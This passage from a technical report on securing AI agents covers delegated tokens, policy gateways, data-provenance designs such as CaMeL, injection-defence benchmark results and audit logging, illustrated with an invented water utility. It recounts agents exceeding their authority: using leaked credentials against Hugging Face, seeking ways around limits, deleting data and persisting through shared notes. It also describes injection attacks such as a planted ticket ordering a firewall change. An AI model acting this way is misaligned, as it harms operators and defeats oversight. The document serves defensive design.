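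  "scope": "router-7:read router-7:move-traffic",
  "iat": 1796091000,
  "exp": 1796091300
}
```

The first line identifies the server that issued the token, and "aud" (audience) names the only service that should accept it. The engineer is listed as the subject, "sub", because the agent is using her authority, and the agent is listed as the actor, "act". The last two lines give the times of issue and expiry in seconds since the start of 1970. The token works for 300 seconds, from 02:10 to 02:15 UTC on 1 December 2026. A signature, omitted here, lets the gateway detect any alteration. The harness should keep the token out of the model's input so that injected text cannot get the model to repeat it.

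RFC 8693 makes the actor token optional, and an exchange without one can produce a token that names only the engineer. The standard calls this impersonation, and it leaves the same gap in the log as a borrowed login. Each authorization server also decides how much permission to grant, so a badly configured server could return a broader token than the ones it received. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a request specify one action on one resource where ordinary scopes are too coarse. The rules on individual tool calls build on that kind of detail.

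### Proving which program is calling

In the second step, the agent has to prove its own identity. It could do so with a secret key stored in a file, but an agent can find and use a credential stored that way, as the PocketOS agent did. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) avoids the stored secret. When a program requests an identity, a small service on the machine checks facts the operating system can confirm, such as the account the program runs under and the software package it came from. If these match an entry that administrators registered beforehand, the service gives the program a short-lived certificate and keeps renewing it. Security engineers call an identity issued this way a workload identity.

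The certificate proves that the expected software is running. It stays valid after an injected instruction redirects the model, and two agents running in the same process would share it.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that lets an agent discover and call outside tools and data sources. Booth and colleagues describe OAuth as MCP's primary method for authorizing agents. Under the protocol's authorization rules, the agent's software requests a token for one tool server. That server must reject tokens meant for any other service, and it must not pass the agent's token to other services. Without these rules, a ticketing tool that received the utility agent's token could present it to the router gateway, and the gateway would treat the tool's requests as the agent's.

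However, authorization is optional in MCP, and tools on the agent's own machine usually take their credentials from local settings, so an organisation that uses MCP may have none of these checks. NIST also points to elicitation, an MCP feature for requesting more information from the user during a task. If the engineer enters her password in response to such a request, the agent can still impersonate her. The protocol's documentation warns against using elicitation for sensitive information.

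### Chains of sub-agents

The agent's token should permit only actions that the engineer may take, that the utility allows the agent to take whoever it is acting for, and that the task needs. Each sub-agent's token should carry a subset of its parent's permissions. In the illustration, the engineer may change 40 devices, the agent is limited to 12 routers, and tonight's task concerns one of them. A sub-agent that counts errors gets permission only to read that router. If a malicious status message misleads the sub-agent, its token still doesn't allow it to change anything.

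RFC 8693 can record such a chain by placing one "act" entry inside another. But services must base their decisions only on the main entries and the current actor, and the earlier names are only a record. The service also has to trust the authorization server to have recorded the chain correctly. The Cloud Security Alliance has proposed that every delegation carry its own signed statement of who authorized whom, when, and for what. Any service could then verify the whole chain without consulting a central registry, and reject a link that widened the permissions. The proposal is an industry opinion piece and does not report a test of the scheme. Transaction Tokens, a specification that NIST mentions, are meant to carry the context of an authorization along such a chain so that authority shrinks at each step.

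Even a perfect chain controls only the authority that agents receive through it. OpenAI's agents, for example, used leaked Hugging Face credentials without going through an authorization server that could have narrowed them. Agents can also combine their permissions. A sub-agent that is allowed to read confidential maps and another that is allowed to send email can together leak a map if they can exchange messages. At the October conference, Felipe Fernandez of the security vendor Fortinet Federal recommended dividing work among agents so that each has only the privileges it needs for its own actions. That limits what one misled agent can do, but the organisation still has to control what the agents pass to each other.

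### How long an agent keeps its access after revocation

Many services check only a token's signature and expiry, without contacting the authorization server, so a token that staff have revoked still works until it expires. The number of calls an agent can make after revocation is at most its call rate multiplied by the token's remaining lifetime.

| Agent's speed | One-hour token | Five-minute token |
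|---|---|---|
| Two calls a second | 7,200 | 600 |
| One call every ten seconds | 360 | 30 |

These are the worst cases, in which staff revoke the token just after the server issues it. If they revoke it at a random moment in its lifetime, the average is half as many. The calculation also assumes that the authorization server refuses to issue the agent another token. If renewal is automatic and nobody has turned it off, the agent keeps its access even when each token lasts only five minutes.

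A short token lifetime does not limit what an agent does before somebody decides to stop it. OpenAI's responders began stopping their agents five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July. An agent making two calls a second would make about 40,000 calls in that time, far more than the difference in calls between the two kinds of token. A short lifetime also does not protect against a single destructive request like the one that caused PocketOS to lose its data.

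The service can instead check the token with the authorization server on every call, which OAuth calls introspection. Revocation then takes effect at the next call. However, this adds traffic, delays each call, and makes the service depend on one server. With 500 agents making two calls a second, the server must handle 1,000 checks a second, whereas renewing five-minute tokens for the same agents takes fewer than two requests a second. A service can reduce traffic by remembering each answer for 30 seconds, but an agent may then make up to 60 more calls after its token is revoked.

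If the central server fails, the service must either refuse every call or accept calls it cannot check. This is awkward for the utility agent, because the broken link it is supposed to repair may be the one connecting the gateway to the authorization server. One compromise is to accept short-lived tokens for reading telemetry but require a central check before any firewall change.

A long task that continues after the engineer has gone home, however, needs authority that outlasts her session. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, South's white paper on agents and login standards, treats this lasting delegation as a separate use case. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop listed credential revocation among the areas that need more attention. During an incident, responders need to consider more than the token when deciding what to revoke first.

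### Stolen and forged tokens

Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. The Salesloft Drift theft shows how much access a collection of them can give. Drift, Salesloft's chat agent, held tokens for its customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales and support records. According to Salesloft, an intruder had access to its code repositories between March and June 2025 and later took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment.

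Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that the thieves used the stolen Drift tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. They then searched the data for passwords and keys to other services. Google estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens.

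No AI model misbehaved in this case, so it is evidence about tokens rather than agents' choices. The victims had all delegated access to the same supplier, and a single break-in there exposed all of them. The tokens that Salesloft revoked included refresh tokens, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens. A thief with a refresh token can replace each access token when it expires, so limiting access tokens to five minutes would not have been enough.

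Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) makes a stolen token less useful. The program creates a private key, the authorization server ties the token to that key, and every request must include a fresh signature from that key. A thief who finds the token in a log or configuration file cannot produce the signature, but one who controls the machine where the program runs may be able to, unless the key is in hardware that does not release it. Whether DPoP would have stopped the Drift thieves therefore depends on where Drift would have kept its keys.

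Attackers can forge tokens as well as steal them. In 2023, intruders used a stolen Microsoft signing key to create valid tokens and read email at US government departments. Expiry times offer little protection against forgery, because the forger can set them. NIST addresses both dangers in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (IR 8587), where an assertion is a signed statement about who somebody is. NIST (2026) announced the final version on 15 September. The guide covers tokens in general rather than AI, but NIST plans to apply it in its agent identity project. The October incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA also refer to it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

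### Recognising another organisation's agent

The water utility has a single authorization server with a record of every engineer and agent, but an equipment supplier that receives a request from the utility's agent has no such record. Tobin South and colleagues, in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), propose extending existing login standards with three linked tokens. One identifies the user, another describes the agent, and a delegation token connects the two and limits what the agent may do. The supplier could then check that the agent was acting for a real person at the utility.

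*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) focuses on the agent itself. It suggests that each running instance of an AI system could carry an identifier linked to information such as its developer, certifications and past incidents. This could have helped Hugging Face, which had to shut out an intruder without knowing whose it was. But OpenAI's agents broke in with leaked credentials, and an agent doing that has good reason to omit its identifier. IDs would therefore help most with agents that stay within their rules, unless services start refusing or restricting visitors without one.

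That step would also affect people. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks why anyone wants to identify agents and what identifying them implies for the people they act for. A token that names engineer 17 in every request helps an investigator at the utility, but it also lets each outside supplier see which employee was on shift and what she was working on. The utility could instead send outsiders a code and keep the record of whom it stands for to itself.

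### The NIST project

The February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues was mainly a list of questions. It came from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example security systems from commercial products. The paper focused on agents within an organisation and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Galluzzo (2026), who leads NIST's work on digital identity, says in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. Elsewhere he put the number at about 650, most with dozens of pages attached. The NCCoE has since decided to cover consumer uses as well.

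Respondents disagreed about whether existing standards can be adapted to agents or something new is needed. The larger group favours adaptation, Galluzzo said in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. A reader from Hushmesh, a company that works on cryptographic identifiers, argued for the minority view in a comment under NIST's August post. The reader said that an agent's identity is only as trustworthy as the organisation that runs it, so a service dealing with a chain of agents from several organisations has to trust all of those organisations. Hushmesh has a commercial interest in a new architecture, but the objection is sound, and token exchange does not resolve it. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains login standards, told NIST of a more immediate gap, which is that agent systems need fine-grained decisions from identity infrastructure that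 is still maturing.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) sets out ten principles. Each agent should have an identity separate from that of the person it works for and be traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current standards and products do not yet fully meet all ten principles.

The NCCoE intends to write a draft project description, but *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* gives no date for it. The centre is taking comments continuously in the meantime. The principles will then guide demonstrations in company and consumer settings, followed by a practice guide with example designs and build details. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains OAuth, is continuing work on the protocols. Its November meeting in San Francisco included a new session on tracing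 what agents do with delegated authority.

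## How can an agent's permissions be held to its task?

A token can limit the utility agent to one router for five minutes, but within those limits the agent can still make any call the router accepts. Holding an agent to its task requires more specific rules, enforced by something outside the model.

### Why a rule in the prompt is not access control

The easiest place to put a rule is the agent's instructions. The engineer at the invented water utility could write "never change the firewall in front of the pumps", and the model would usually comply. In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend instructions that state the task's scope and any restrictions. Such instructions prevent some mistakes and make it easier to show afterwards that an agent broke a stated limit.

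However, the model receives the rule as text, alongside the tickets and telemetry, and other text can lead the model to disregard it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may bypass their system-level instructions to achieve an objective.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a related defence, which repeats the user's request around any untrusted text the agent reads. The test used open-ended tasks and prompt injections that adapted to the defence. With an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, the reminder reduced the share of successful attacks from 59.1% to 51.1%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 50.5% to 53.6%. A firm prohibition might do somewhat better, because a reminder restates the task rather than forbidding an action. But more than half of the attacks succeeded against both models despite the reminder, which is too many for a security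 control.

### One tool call through a gateway

A gateway checks what the model requests, whatever led the model to request it. At the water utility, a call could pass through it like this:

1. The model produces a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments such as a device and a port number. The harness sends it to the gateway with the run's token.
2. The gateway verifies the token and finds the policy for this run.
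3. It compares the tool's name and arguments with the rules. No model takes part, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same answer.
4. The gateway allows the call, denies it, or holds it until a person decides.
5. If the answer is yes, the gateway carries out the call and returns the result. If it is no, the gateway returns an error or stops the run.

The gateway only works if the agent cannot change the policy or reach the routers another way, such as by logging in to one directly from a command line. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between two ways of installing its system. As a separate proxy, the system needs no changes to the agent but misses any tools built into the agent's software. As a library, it covers those tools too, but it runs inside the agent's software, so an agent that can edit that software might remove it.

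The permission check also has to happen on every call. The Australian-led guidance describes a hypothetical customer-support agent that checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker later compromises a scheduling component that the agent uses, and the agent runs account-management functions based on the old check, although they required a new one.

### Rules on tools and their arguments

Progent, a research system from two American universities and the National University of Singapore, applies this kind of check. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a named tool when their arguments meet certain conditions. A rule can also specify whether Progent responds to a blocked call by stopping the agent, asking the user, or returning an error message. Progent applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.

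Writing a new policy by hand for every task would take too long, so Progent has a language model write one from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy only lets the agent search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack, so the agent needs more tools. The language model proposes an update that adds them, and a later update restricts the Slack message to one recipient. If one of the messages contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, Progent blocks the call because the policy doesn't allow the agent to send email.

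Injected text could also cause the policy-writing model to add that permission, so Progent compares each new policy with the old one. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, looks for a tool call that the new policy allows and the old one forbids. If there is none, the update is a narrowing, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, the update is an expansion and needs approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions therefore cannot expand, whatever text the policy-writing model has processed.

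Automating the policy adds model calls. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy may need an update, and if so it writes one. A run with 20 tool calls would need at least 21 extra model calls, counting the one that writes the first policy. A fixed policy written by hand needs none and suits an agent that does the same few jobs every night.

### A policy for the utility agent

The following policy uses a simplified version of Progent's notation. It is for an invented run in which the utility agent investigates data loss at router 7.

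```
allow   read_ticket      when queue == "network"
allow   read_counters    when device == "router-7"
allow   open_ticket      when queue == "repairs"
allow   move_traffic     when device == "router-7" and to_port in [5, 6]
forbid  restart_device   when device == "router-7", fallback: ask the engineer
forbid  change_firewall  always, fallback: stop the run
```

The agent first asks to read router 7's error counts. The second rule matches, and the gateway carries out the call without involving anybody.

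The agent then moves the traffic to port 5, but the errors continue, so it requests a router restart, which would cut off the pumping station's data for two minutes. The gateway holds the call and shows the engineer the device, the action and the expected interruption. It takes these details from the call and the utility's records, because injected text could have shaped the model's explanation. She approves one restart, and any further restart would need her approval again.

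Next, the agent reads a ticket in which an attacker has written that the router's manufacturer requires rule 14 on the plant firewall to be disabled. The model acts on this claim and sends a request to disable the rule. The request matches the last line of the policy, so the gateway stops the run without reading the ticket or having to recognise the attack.

A blocked tool call doesn't have to end the run. By default, Progent returns a message that includes the words "Please try other tools or arguments", which lets an agent recover from an injection and finish its real task. Sending that message is unwise when the agent is already looking for a way around its limits, as OpenAI's agents were in July.

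The policy still has a gap. If the ticket had merely listed port 6 as tested and ready when nothing was connected to it, the agent would have asked to move traffic there. The fourth rule would have allowed the move, because it limits which ports the agent may use but does not depend on who chose the port, and the pumping station would have lost its link.

### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind presented in 2025, closes this gap by separating the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts facts from untrusted material when the plan calls for them. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

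At the water utility, the engineer might ask the agent to find the router named in the latest ticket and, if that router is losing data, move its traffic to port 5. The privileged model writes the whole plan first. The quarantined model then reads the ticket and returns one value, the router's name. An order in the ticket to disable a firewall rule can't enter the plan, because the privileged model never reads the ticket. An attacker who writes the ticket can change only the router's name.

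The interpreter also labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks those labels against a policy before each tool call. The utility's policy could allow a ticket to determine which router is examined but never which port receives the traffic. A port number from a ticket, such as 6, would then fail the check even if that port were otherwise allowed.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two protections. The fixed plan provides control-flow integrity, meaning that outsiders cannot add or reorder steps. It does not provide data-flow security, because outsiders can still influence the values that steps use and the conditions that select between branches. In the paper's tests with agents that operate a screen, a fake cookie notice could lead the agent down a branch that the plan already contained, an attack known as branch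 steering. CaMeL's labels can protect a tool with a clear meaning, such as one that sends email, but the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen, so it might log in or delete a file. An organisation that wants enforceable rules should therefore give its agent narrow, named tools rather than a mouse or an unrestricted command line.

Other systems make different compromises. FIDES, from 2025, calls the planning model again after each step but hides the tools' output from it, as Foerster and colleagues explain. According to *PACE* (2026), RTBAS asks the user to confirm a call when its automatic checks cannot establish that the data is trustworthy or safe to disclose.

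CaMeL has several practical limits. It cannot easily handle a task whose steps are in an untrusted document, such as "follow the procedure in the ticket". *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) notes that CaMeL's plans must be written in a restricted form of Python, in which the agent cannot define its own functions, and run on a special interpreter. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that developers have to weaken such defences for some kinds of task, and identifies holes in CaMeL's own. *PACE* points out that in some deployments the planning model, which is supposed to see only trusted text, also reads descriptions written by attackers. For example, an outside supplier's description of its tool could contain an injection.

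CaMeL also assumes that the planning model is trustworthy. That is reasonable when the danger is a malicious ticket, but CaMeL would not have helped much against agents that decided by themselves to attack Hugging Face, because the plan would have come from the trusted model. Rules on tool calls still apply in that case, since they apply regardless of what led to the call.

### Network allowlists and single-use environments

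Rules on tool calls cover only actions that pass through the gateway. An agent that can run code may write a program that opens its own network connections. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore advise organisations to limit an agent's network access, where possible with a strict allowlist, and to route any access it needs through a monitored gateway. An allowlist names the permitted destinations and blocks everything else. The utility agent's allowlist might contain the telemetry server, the ticket system and the router gateway.

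Each destination on the list also gives the agent some indirect access to whatever that destination can reach, as happened with OpenAI's package store. Before adding the internal update server, the utility would have to find out what that server can fetch and for whom.

An agent can also send the wrong content through a permitted channel. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits outgoing email, where an injected prompt can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message. An allowlist checks only the destination, so restricting the content requires other controls, such as CaMeL's labels on who may read a value.

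The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure alongside network limits. The organisation creates a fresh environment for each run and destroys it at the end, so any program or password an agent leaves behind is gone before the next run starts. The agencies also advise restricting communication between agents to intended channels. A fresh environment gives little protection if every run writes to the same shared store, which is how OpenAI's agents left notes for one another. The utility could let its agents download packages from a read-only copy, so that none of them can add a file.

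The same guidance tells organisations to map and restrict the ways an agent could persist, and singles out two: copying the model's weights (the numbers that define the model) to another machine, and running a model where nobody monitors it. The first mainly concerns developers, because the utility probably never holds the weights. The second could happen at the utility if its agent could send work to an outside AI service, whose reasoning and output would not appear in the utility's records.

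### Permissions that end with the task

Some permissions that are safe to grant for ten minutes would be dangerous to leave in place for a year. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend just-in-time credentials, which an agent receives only when it needs them, for high-impact actions. They also recommend revoking extra rights as soon as the sub-task is finished. In the water utility illustration, the engineer's approval could create a permission that covers one restart of router 7 and ends after the restart, after ten minutes, or when somebody closes the ticket, whichever comes first.

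The gateway needs a signal that the task is over. The signal should come from the ticket system or a timer, because an agent responsible for sending it could keep its rights by never doing so. The agencies also say that agents must not change their own privileges, and that they may delegate without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

Ending a permission does not undo what the agent did with it. If the engineer lets the agent open a port in the office firewall for a test, the port stays open after the permission expires. The gateway could save the old setting before the change and restore it when the permission ends, but it could not restore a deleted database this way.

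### How the defences performed in tests

AgentDojo, a test set from 2024, has become the usual way to compare such defences. It simulates a bank, a travel service, the Slack messaging system and an office workspace. An agent tries to carry out ordinary requests with simulated tools, and some of the material it reads contains an injected instruction. Researchers count how often the agent follows the injected instruction and how often it completes the user's task.

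Shi and colleagues found that Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% for an agent built on GPT-4o. The initial policy alone cut it to 2.5%, so most of the benefit came from rules written before the agent read anything. On Agent Security Bench, a second test set with ten kinds of agent, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. The researchers say the agents completed about as many tasks as before. They excluded two AgentDojo attacks that mislead an agent into choosing a different hotel because they considered these attacks unrealistic and outside their scope.

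AgentDojo's injected instructions are fixed, so a defence can do well by recognising their wording. *AutoDojo* generates new injections and adapts them to the defence, using only information about which earlier ones worked. Ma and colleagues used it to test ten defences with five models. The table gives their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, combined across the banking, Slack and travel tasks.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
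|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 50.4% | 34.7% |
| Reminder in the prompt | 63.2% | 45.0% | 29.6% |
| PIGuard, a filter for injected text | 33.3% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| Progent | 57.9% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| ROPE, which tracks where values came from | 59.6% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| CaMeL | 28.1% | 0.3% | at most 0.3% |

Adaptive attacks did worse than fixed ones against an undefended agent because *AutoDojo* must produce injections that differ from the ones it starts with. The PIGuard filter blocked every fixed attack on all five models, but adaptive attacks got past it in 28.0% of cases with GPT-4o-mini.

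CaMeL stopped nearly everything, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks. With Claude Haiku 4.5, completion fell from 70.2% to 40.4%. CaMeL is also expensive to run. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) used it on one test set but judged it impractical for another several times larger. Foerster and colleagues used a similar design for agents that operate a screen. It retained up to 57% of the best models' performance but needed much longer plans, averaging about 41 tool calls instead of 5.

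Adaptive attacks on Progent with GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 7.7% of cases, well above the 1.0% that its developers report. The gap probably comes from the weaker model and the different selection of tasks and attacks. Adaptation does not explain it, because fixed attacks succeeded in about 8% of cases in the same setup. An organisation should therefore test a defence with its own agent and tools rather than rely on a published percentage.

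The comparison may also be biased, since Ma and several co-authors developed ROPE. Most of the models tested are small or old by late 2026 standards. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed only 0.3% of the fixed injections without any defence, so the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of defence. All these tests use text planted by an outsider, so they do not measure how well the same controls restrain an agent that exceeds its task on its own initiative.

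### Open-ended tasks

Policies are easiest to write when the agent's needs are known in advance. *AgentDyn* (2026), a newer test set, has more open-ended tasks in simulated coding, shopping and everyday settings. The material the agent reads during these tasks also contains helpful instructions that it should follow. Nearly all the defences that had been close to perfect on older tests performed poorly on this one.

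Ma and colleagues found that agents using GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of the *AgentDyn* tasks with no defence and 6.7% with Progent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, completion fell from 36.7% to 1.7%. They explain that when a request doesn't specify the action, Progent often allows only tools that read. Such an agent is fairly safe, but it cannot finish the job, and its manager will be tempted to loosen the rules. With ROPE, agents using GPT-4o-mini completed 43.3% of tasks, so a defence does not have to reduce completion severely.

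Vague requests also make attacks more likely to succeed where the controls are weaker. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user specified. With GPT-4o-mini and the PIGuard filter, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user named the action and all its details, and in 54.2% when the user left the action to outside text, as in "do everything on my to-do list". The engineer can reduce her risk by asking the agent to investigate data loss at router 7 rather than to deal with tonight's tickets.

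*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) observes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make errors in writing them. It adds that malicious tool results might lead an update to relax the rules. Comparing the old and new policies prevents such a change only if whoever approves expansions refuses the bad ones. For *Agent-Sentry*, researchers had to write policies for three agents that Progent's published set did not cover, after inspecting the data in each agent's environment. A utility would have to repeat this work whenever it added a tool or reorganised its network.

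Progent lets organisations layer their policies. A general policy applies to every task, and neither the user nor the policy-writing model can override what it forbids. The utility could carefully write a few general rules, such as the ban on firewall changes, and leave the details of each run to the automatic policy. A mistake in a run's policy would then do less damage.

### Harm from permitted steps

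Two links connect a pumping station to the invented utility's network. The policy allows the agent to take either one out of service for repair. If the agent takes out the second link while the first is still down, both calls comply with the policy, but the station is cut off. Checking each call separately cannot prevent this, so the gateway needs a rule about the state of the network, for example that every station must keep at least one working link.

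Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL to cover rules about a whole run. One of their examples is a security team whose agent may isolate a computer from the network only with the incident response team's approval. Written in temporal logic, which describes how events follow one another, the rule is

Always(isolated(host) ⇒ approved(host, isolation))

CaMeL would start the plan and detect the missing approval only at the isolation step, perhaps after a long analysis. *CaMeLoT* converts the plan into a diagram of every possible sequence of steps and searches it before the agent calls any tool. If a sequence breaks the rule, the planning model receives it as an example and tries to repair the plan. Because the method simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans.

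This requires a complete plan in advance, and an agent that chooses each step based on the last result does not have one. A gateway for such an agent can instead keep a history of the run and check each call against it. The history should also cover other runs, because two agents could each disable one of the links. Even then, the gateway prevents only combinations that someone thought to forbid.

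Some attacks do harm without exceeding the permissions a task requires, such as tricking an agent into preferring one legitimate product over another. Shi and colleagues exclude these attacks from their scope, along with false statements in the agent's written answers. If the utility agent wrongly reports that router 7 is healthy, no rule on tool calls will catch the error.

### When to ask a person

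A person's approval may catch what the rules miss, but it becomes less reliable when people have to give it too often. Suppose the utility's agents make 1,000 tool calls a night. If the engineer spends 20 seconds on each, she will need more than five and a half hours. Nearly all the calls will be harmless, so she will learn that approving them is almost always right and may stop reading them. Shi and colleagues likewise argue that approving every call takes too much effort and removes the benefit of having an agent.

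Experiments with Progent suggest how much habitual approval could weaken it. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time when every proposed policy expansion was accepted, as a reviewer who always clicks "yes" would do. When a person carefully reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, attack success fell to 0%. The difference is small because the rules had already blocked most attacks. Careless reviewers would do far more harm in a system that relied on approval alone. The careful reviewer also had few decisions to make, since only 6% of policy updates were expansions. But the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness and did not study tired staff.

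The usual response is to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to have a person approve those where an error would do serious harm, including system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. If 20 of the 1,000 calls need it, the engineer can spend two minutes on each and finish in 40 minutes.

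The agencies suggest that several agents approve moderate-risk actions, and that a human also approve high-stakes ones. Agreement between agents is weaker evidence than it appears if they all run on the same model or read the same malicious ticket.

Classifying actions by reversibility requires accurate knowledge of the systems involved. PocketOS would have considered the loss of a storage volume recoverable if it had believed its backups were stored separately. A reversible action can also do harm before anyone reverses it, as the two-minute restart of router 7 might during a flood. The gateway's rules should therefore depend on the time and the conditions at the station as well as the type of action.

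### The agencies' advice on technical controls

The first of the ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA concerns technical controls and has ten items. The agencies wrote these items for training and evaluation, so the right-hand column only illustrates what a deployer might do.

| Item | Advice | At the invented water utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Limit access to what the task needs | A separate policy for each run |
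| 1.2 | Use single-use infrastructure; restrict communication between agents | A new environment every night, with no shared folder |
| 1.3 | State the scope and restrictions in the instructions | "Investigate router 7; do not change firewalls" |
| 1.4 | Find and restrict ways to persist or communicate without authorization | No right to create accounts or scheduled jobs |
| 1.5 | Use a network allowlist and a monitored gateway | Three permitted destinations |
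| 1.6 | Write a policy of responses to defined scenarios, and automate its enforcement | A request to change a firewall stops the run |
| 1.7 | Build ways to block, contain or terminate agents quickly | A switch at the gateway that rejects all of an agent's calls |
| 1.8 | Expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities | A search for old passwords and direct routes to the routers before the first run |
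| 1.9 | Test the controls with people and AI systems before use | Attempts to get past the gateway on a copy of the network |
| 1.10 | Follow good engineering practice | Prompt updates for the gateway and the ticket system |

Item 1.8 changes how an organisation should judge the other items. A security team that would normally leave a forgotten internal password in place for months should assume an agent will find it during its first difficult task. The gateway software may also have flaws, so the utility needs a second barrier behind it. The routers could refuse logins from any machine except the gateway, and the firewall in front of the pumps could accept changes only from an engineer physically at the console.

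The tests in item 1.9 could themselves cause harm. The agencies say organisations should use AI systems to attack their controls only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. The breaches in the tests run by OpenAI and Anthropic began in environments that the testers believed they had closed off. For the utility, this means attacking a copy of the gateway that has no cable, password or software connection to the real one, and having someone who didn't build the copy check that no such connection exists.

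## What should be recorded about an agent, and what makes the record trustworthy?

When a gateway rule fails or a permitted action does harm, an investigator has to work out what the agent did, using only what the organisation decided to record beforehand. The organisation should therefore base that decision on the questions an investigator will ask.

### From an investigator's questions to log fields

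| Question | Fields that help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | Agent name and run number; versions of the model and harness |
| For whom? | The person who delegated the authority; the task or ticket |
| On what input? | The instructions, and every text the model received before the call |
| With which permission? | Token number; the policy rule that applied; who approved the call, and when |
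| With what effect? | The tool and its arguments; the setting before and after; confirmation from the system that changed |

SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* lists six kinds of evidence that responders need, most of which overlap with these fields. It adds an inventory of the tools available to the agent and a record of where the agent's output went. The inventory helps an investigator search for unnoticed actions.

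In the water utility illustration, suppose the engineer starts a run to test a new telemetry collector, which needs port 8443 open on the office firewall for half an hour. The policy for this run lets the agent open that port with her approval. The gateway could record the change like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-03T01:42:07Z",
  "trace": "7c1e9a40d2b85f36a1904be27d63c8f5",
  "step": "5e02c7a91bd4f863",
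  "agent": "network-agent/run-8911",
  "model": "developer-model-4, version of 2026-11-12",
  "run_setup": "snapshot-8911",
  "acting_for": "engineer-17",
  "task": "ticket 5520: test the new telemetry collector",
  "input": ["instructions-8911", "ticket-5520-v2", "office-fw-2-settings"],
  "tool": "change_firewall",
  "arguments": { "device": "office-fw-2", "port": 8443, "action": "open" },
  "token": "token-30417",
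  "rule": "policy 12, line 3: allow with approval",
  "approval": "engineer-17 at 01:41:52Z",
  "decision": "allowed",
  "before": "port 8443 closed",
  "after": "port 8443 open",
  "confirmed_by": "office-fw-2 log, entry 88213",
  "close_by": "2026-12-03T02:12:07Z"
}
```

The gateway reads the firewall's settings itself before and after the change, so those fields do not depend on the agent's report. The record contains the token's number but not the token, because otherwise anyone who read the log could use the token until it expired. The names under "input" refer to full texts in a separate store. These names include the ticket's version, since somebody could edit the ticket after the agent reads it. "Snapshot-8911" refers to settings that the utility saves once at the start of the run, such as the tool descriptions and the harness version.

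The gateway should write a similar record when it refuses a call. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to preserve rejected actions and tool calls, according to the National Law Review. The firewall doesn't log a refused request, because the request never reaches it, but that request may be the earliest evidence that an agent is acting outside its task.

### Where the evidence comes from

No single system holds all these facts. The gateway can record the call and the decision, but the investigator also needs evidence from other sources, partly to check the gateway's records.

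| Source | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The text it received and produced, including any available reasoning | Whether a requested action took place |
| Harness | Tool calls, results and the start of sub-agents | What a program does after the agent launches it |
| Host, the machine the agent runs on | Programs started; files opened or changed | The reason, and effects on other machines |
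| Network | Connections, destinations and amounts of data | Usually the content, because most traffic is encrypted |
| Identity provider, the service that signs in people and agents | Tokens issued, to whom and with what limits | Passwords and stolen tokens used without contacting it |
| Receiving system, here the firewall | The change, its time and the account | What led to the request |

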